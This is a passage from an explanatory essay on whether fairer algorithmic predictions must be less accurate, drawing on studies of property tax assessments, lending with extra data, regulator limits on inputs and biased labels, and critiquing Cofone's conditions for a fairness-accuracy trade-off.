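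Restricted rules may also affect what people choose to do. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that such an admissions system favours applicants in fields that already attract more women, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated fields such as machine learning. A woman who wants to study machine learning then has a reason to apply in another field, which would worsen the existing imbalance.

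Separate cutoffs for men and women never put a lower-scoring woman ahead of a higher-scoring one, and an employer can set them so that no woman loses a place. But they treat a man and a woman with the same score differently, and Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that in some settings people may regard this as discrimination too.

### Better information about everyone

Many real systems are far from the frontier, so they can become both fairer and more accurate. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, found a large example in American property taxes. Local officials estimate what each home is worth, and owners pay tax in proportion to that estimate. The officials usually know much less about a home than its buyer does, so their estimates tend towards the local average, as job applicants' scores do.

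Suppose a county charges a property tax of 1% of assessed value. It assesses a $100,000 home at $140,000 and a $500,000 home at $460,000. The owner of the cheaper home pays 1.4% of its real value, and the owner of the more expensive home pays 0.92%. Smith's team compared assessments with the prices of 26 million homes sold between 2018 and 2023 in 2,844 of the 3,007 US counties. By one of the team's three measures, 98% of counties taxed cheaper homes more heavily in this way. Counties with more accurate assessments also tended to have fairer ones.

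The researchers tested whether better information helps by building two models for each of 2,059 counties. One used three facts about each home, such as its size and age, and the other used every available fact, which added one to twelve more. Accuracy and fairness both changed significantly in 908 counties, and both improved in all but one of them. In the other 1,151 counties, at least one of the two did not change significantly.

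Those simple models may have been easy to improve, so a second experiment started from the official assessments. The researchers added census data about each neighbourhood, such as income, education and age, but not race. This significantly changed accuracy and fairness in 238 of 1,619 counties. Both improved in 229 of those counties, and the other nine showed a trade-off. Average assessments also fell in neighbourhoods where more than about 30% of residents were Black, though the researchers had no data on the race of individual owners.

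More accurate assessments are not always fairer. Owners can appeal an assessment they think is too high, and in Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals correct real errors, but mostly for expensive homes, so owners of cheaper homes end up paying a larger share of the tax. Smith and colleagues prove that fairness must improve if the average assessment stays the same, the errors shrink and the assessments become more spread out. The census data had this effect, because it lowered the estimates for cheap homes and raised them for expensive ones.

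Results elsewhere may be less impressive for two reasons. First, many counties had a lot of room to improve, since only 16% of the assessors' offices in a 2019 survey used statistical models to value homes. Smith's team accepts that trade-offs may be more common where officials already do nearly as well as their data allow. Second, fairness here meant tax in proportion to value, so a perfectly accurate assessment would also be perfectly fair. An employer who wants equal selection rates may not get them even from perfectly accurate predictions if the groups' base rates differ.

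### More data about one group

An organisation can also collect extra data about only the people it predicts badly, which Reich calls affirmative information. Using the survey data on whether people paid their bills, Reich compares this with lowering the cutoff for people with no more than a high-school education. Both methods were meant to raise that group's true positive rate. To simulate extra data, Reich calculated new scores for the group from a much larger set of survey answers, including details of household finances, family structure and whether people had enough to eat. People with more education kept their old scores.

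Reich lowered the cutoff until creditworthy people in both groups had the same chance of a loan. At first, this usually raised that chance more for less-educated people than extra data did at the old cutoff. But borrowers repaid a larger share of the loans when the lender used extra data.

The comparison changed when Reich let the lender choose new cutoffs to maximise profit. Requiring equal true positive rates for both groups made the lender stricter with better-educated people, and the shared rate was between the two groups' earlier rates. Less-educated people gained only a little. When the lender used extra data instead, better-educated people lost almost nothing, and less-educated people gained more than under the equal-rate rule, except when defaults cost the lender very little. When a default cost about 45 times what a repaid loan earned, the lender could make no profitable loans under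 the equal-rate rule.

Reich cautions that the simulation did not include the cost of collecting data, and that extra data may help a group less when the cutoff is low. Better information spreads scores out, which lifts some people above a high cutoff but drops others below a low one.

Predictions also improved only modestly. The average squared error for less-educated people fell from 0.098 to 0.092, or about 6%, even though the new scores used far more information. Some applicants may object to telling a lender whether they can afford food, especially if only people with less education have to answer.

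### Restricting what a system can use

A regulator may worry that a company will use better information only to increase its own accuracy. In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and colleagues (2024) study a case where a company that cares only about accuracy chooses the algorithm, and a regulator who cares about fairness can limit its inputs. The regulator can ban an input or blur it, for example by replacing exact test scores with broad bands. Fairness here means a small difference between two groups' error rates.

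Whether fairness can justify making predictions less accurate for both groups depends on whether each group has the lower error rate under the rule that is best for it. Suppose a hospital uses the best possible rule for one group of patients and still misdiagnoses 30% of them, but only 20% of the other group. Liang and colleagues call the inputs to such a rule group-skewed. Someone who cares enough about equality could then reasonably accept a rule that makes diagnosis worse for both groups in order to narrow the gap. If each group's best rule gives that group the lower error rate, the inputs are group-balanced, and fairness can never justify making both groups worse off.

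The same distinction determines when banning an input helps. If the other inputs are group-balanced, banning group membership makes things worse for every regulator who values both accuracy and fairness, however they weigh the two. If the company may use group membership, banning any other useful input also makes things worse. But once the law forbids using group membership, banning another input can be the best choice for some regulators. Liang's team cites American universities, which may no longer consider race in admissions and might therefore have a reason to drop test scores. These results assume that the regulator can blur inputs precisely, which most real regulators cannot do.

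### Equally accurate models

Two models can make the same number of errors but be wrong about different people. Cofone cites Emily Black and colleagues, who write that there are "almost always multiple possible models with equivalent accuracy" for a task. Finding the least discriminatory of these models is difficult, but Black's team says developers can almost certainly find one that discriminates less than the model they started with. American employers who cannot use separate cutoffs can still search for a less discriminatory model. Cofone also cites Rodolfa and colleagues, who reported negligible trade-offs between fairness and accuracy in machine learning for public policy.

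When outcomes are hard to predict, there should be more models that have similar accuracy but make different decisions. Suppose one model accepts 100 people who each have a 52% chance of success and rejects 100 who each have a 48% chance, and another model does the opposite. The second model makes only eight more errors on average. If the chances were 90% and 10%, it would make 160 more. On a noisy task, a developer can therefore change many decisions with little loss of accuracy.

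An employer might not notice the loss of accuracy. In the example of 1,000 applicants, the rule with equal selection rates differs from the most accurate rule on only 26 people. It makes about five more errors on average, but in about one in five groups of 1,000 it would be at least as accurate by chance.

If a developer trains hundreds of models and picks the one with the smallest gap on past applicants, that small gap may be due to chance and will probably be larger on new applicants. The developer should therefore check the chosen model on records that were not used to train or select it. Once a developer has found the fairest of the most accurate models, narrowing the gap further reduces accuracy.

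### When the label is biased

All these comparisons measure accuracy against the label, which may itself be unfair. Suppose a firm employs 100 men and 100 women, and 40 of each do the job well. Managers give good ratings to all 40 of those men but only 30 of those women. A system that reproduced the ratings perfectly would appear 100% accurate, although it would be wrong about ten women. A system that recognised all 80 good workers would appear only 95% accurate.

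Cofone's argument centres on this point, which he applies to systems trained on past hiring decisions and on arrests. He cites a review of many studies, which found that police are more likely to arrest Black suspects than white suspects. If a fairness requirement makes a system rate fewer Black defendants as high-risk, its predictions may match arrest records less often even if they have become better at predicting crime.

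Separate cutoffs can correct some label bias. In the admissions experiment, the added bias reduced a woman's chance of a positive label to three-quarters of her real chance of deserving admission. If the right cutoff is a real chance of 50%, the cutoff for women on the biased scores should be 37.5%. This lower cutoff makes the decisions less accurate when measured against the biased labels, but more accurate in reality.

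Lipton's team knew how large the bias was because they had created it, but an employer usually has to guess. Someone who thought that half of the deserving women had been wrongly labelled negative would lower the cutoff to 25% and admit women whose real chance of being deserving was only 33%. Cofone accepts that a fairness requirement can correct too much or too little.

A biased label also distorts some measures of fairness. In the firm with 200 employees, the system that copies the managers' ratings has a true positive rate of 100% for both men and women when measured against those ratings, so an audit of equal opportunity would find nothing wrong. An audit of selection rates would show that the system chose 40 men and 30 women, but not whether the difference came from the managers' bias or the employees' work.

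The property tax study has a similar weakness because it treats sale prices as homes' true values. Smith and colleagues cite research which found that homes in mostly Black neighbourhoods were valued up to 23% lower than comparable homes elsewhere. They still think matching assessments to sale prices would be an improvement, because owners in these neighbourhoods currently pay too much tax even for homes whose prices are unfairly low.

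### The dispute over the trade-off

Cofone concludes that fairer predictions must be less accurate only when the measure of fairness does not itself involve accuracy, the label closely tracks what people really want to predict, and the label is unbiased.

The first condition is wrong as Cofone states it. He argues that measures such as equal true positive rates cannot conflict with accuracy, because they are based on how accurate a system is for each group. A perfect system would satisfy these measures, but an imperfect system can also satisfy them by making worse predictions. For example, a system that rejects everybody has a true positive rate of zero for every group. In the example of 1,000 applicants, equalising true positive rates leads to about four extra errors, and Sharma's team estimates a trade-off between accuracy and the same measure in its datasets.

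The second condition is partly right. If a label has little to do with good work, losing accuracy on that label may not matter. But random mistakes in a label can make a real loss of accuracy look smaller than it is. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong at random. Someone with a real chance of 40% then appears to have a chance of 42%. Accepting that person rather than rejecting them adds 0.2 expected errors in reality but only 0.16 in the records.

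The third condition is Cofone's best point, since removing bias from a label can turn an apparent loss of accuracy into a gain. But a trade-off between fairness and accuracy remains, because once the cutoff for women in the admissions example has fallen to 37.5%, lowering it further would reduce real accuracy.

The theorems and the property tax results are compatible. The theorems compare the best possible rules with and without a fairness requirement, using the same information and label. Smith's team compared ordinary models before and after adding information. Neither result supports the claim that every improvement in fairness makes predictions less accurate, and the property tax results do not mean that fairness can always be improved without losing accuracy.

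The size of the loss also depends on treating all errors as equally bad. When the employer in the example equalises selection rates, it interviews 26 more people, of whom about 10 are suitable and 16 are not. This lowers accuracy, but an employer who thinks missing a suitable person is more than 1.5 times as bad as interviewing an unsuitable one would be better off, even if they didn't care about fairness.
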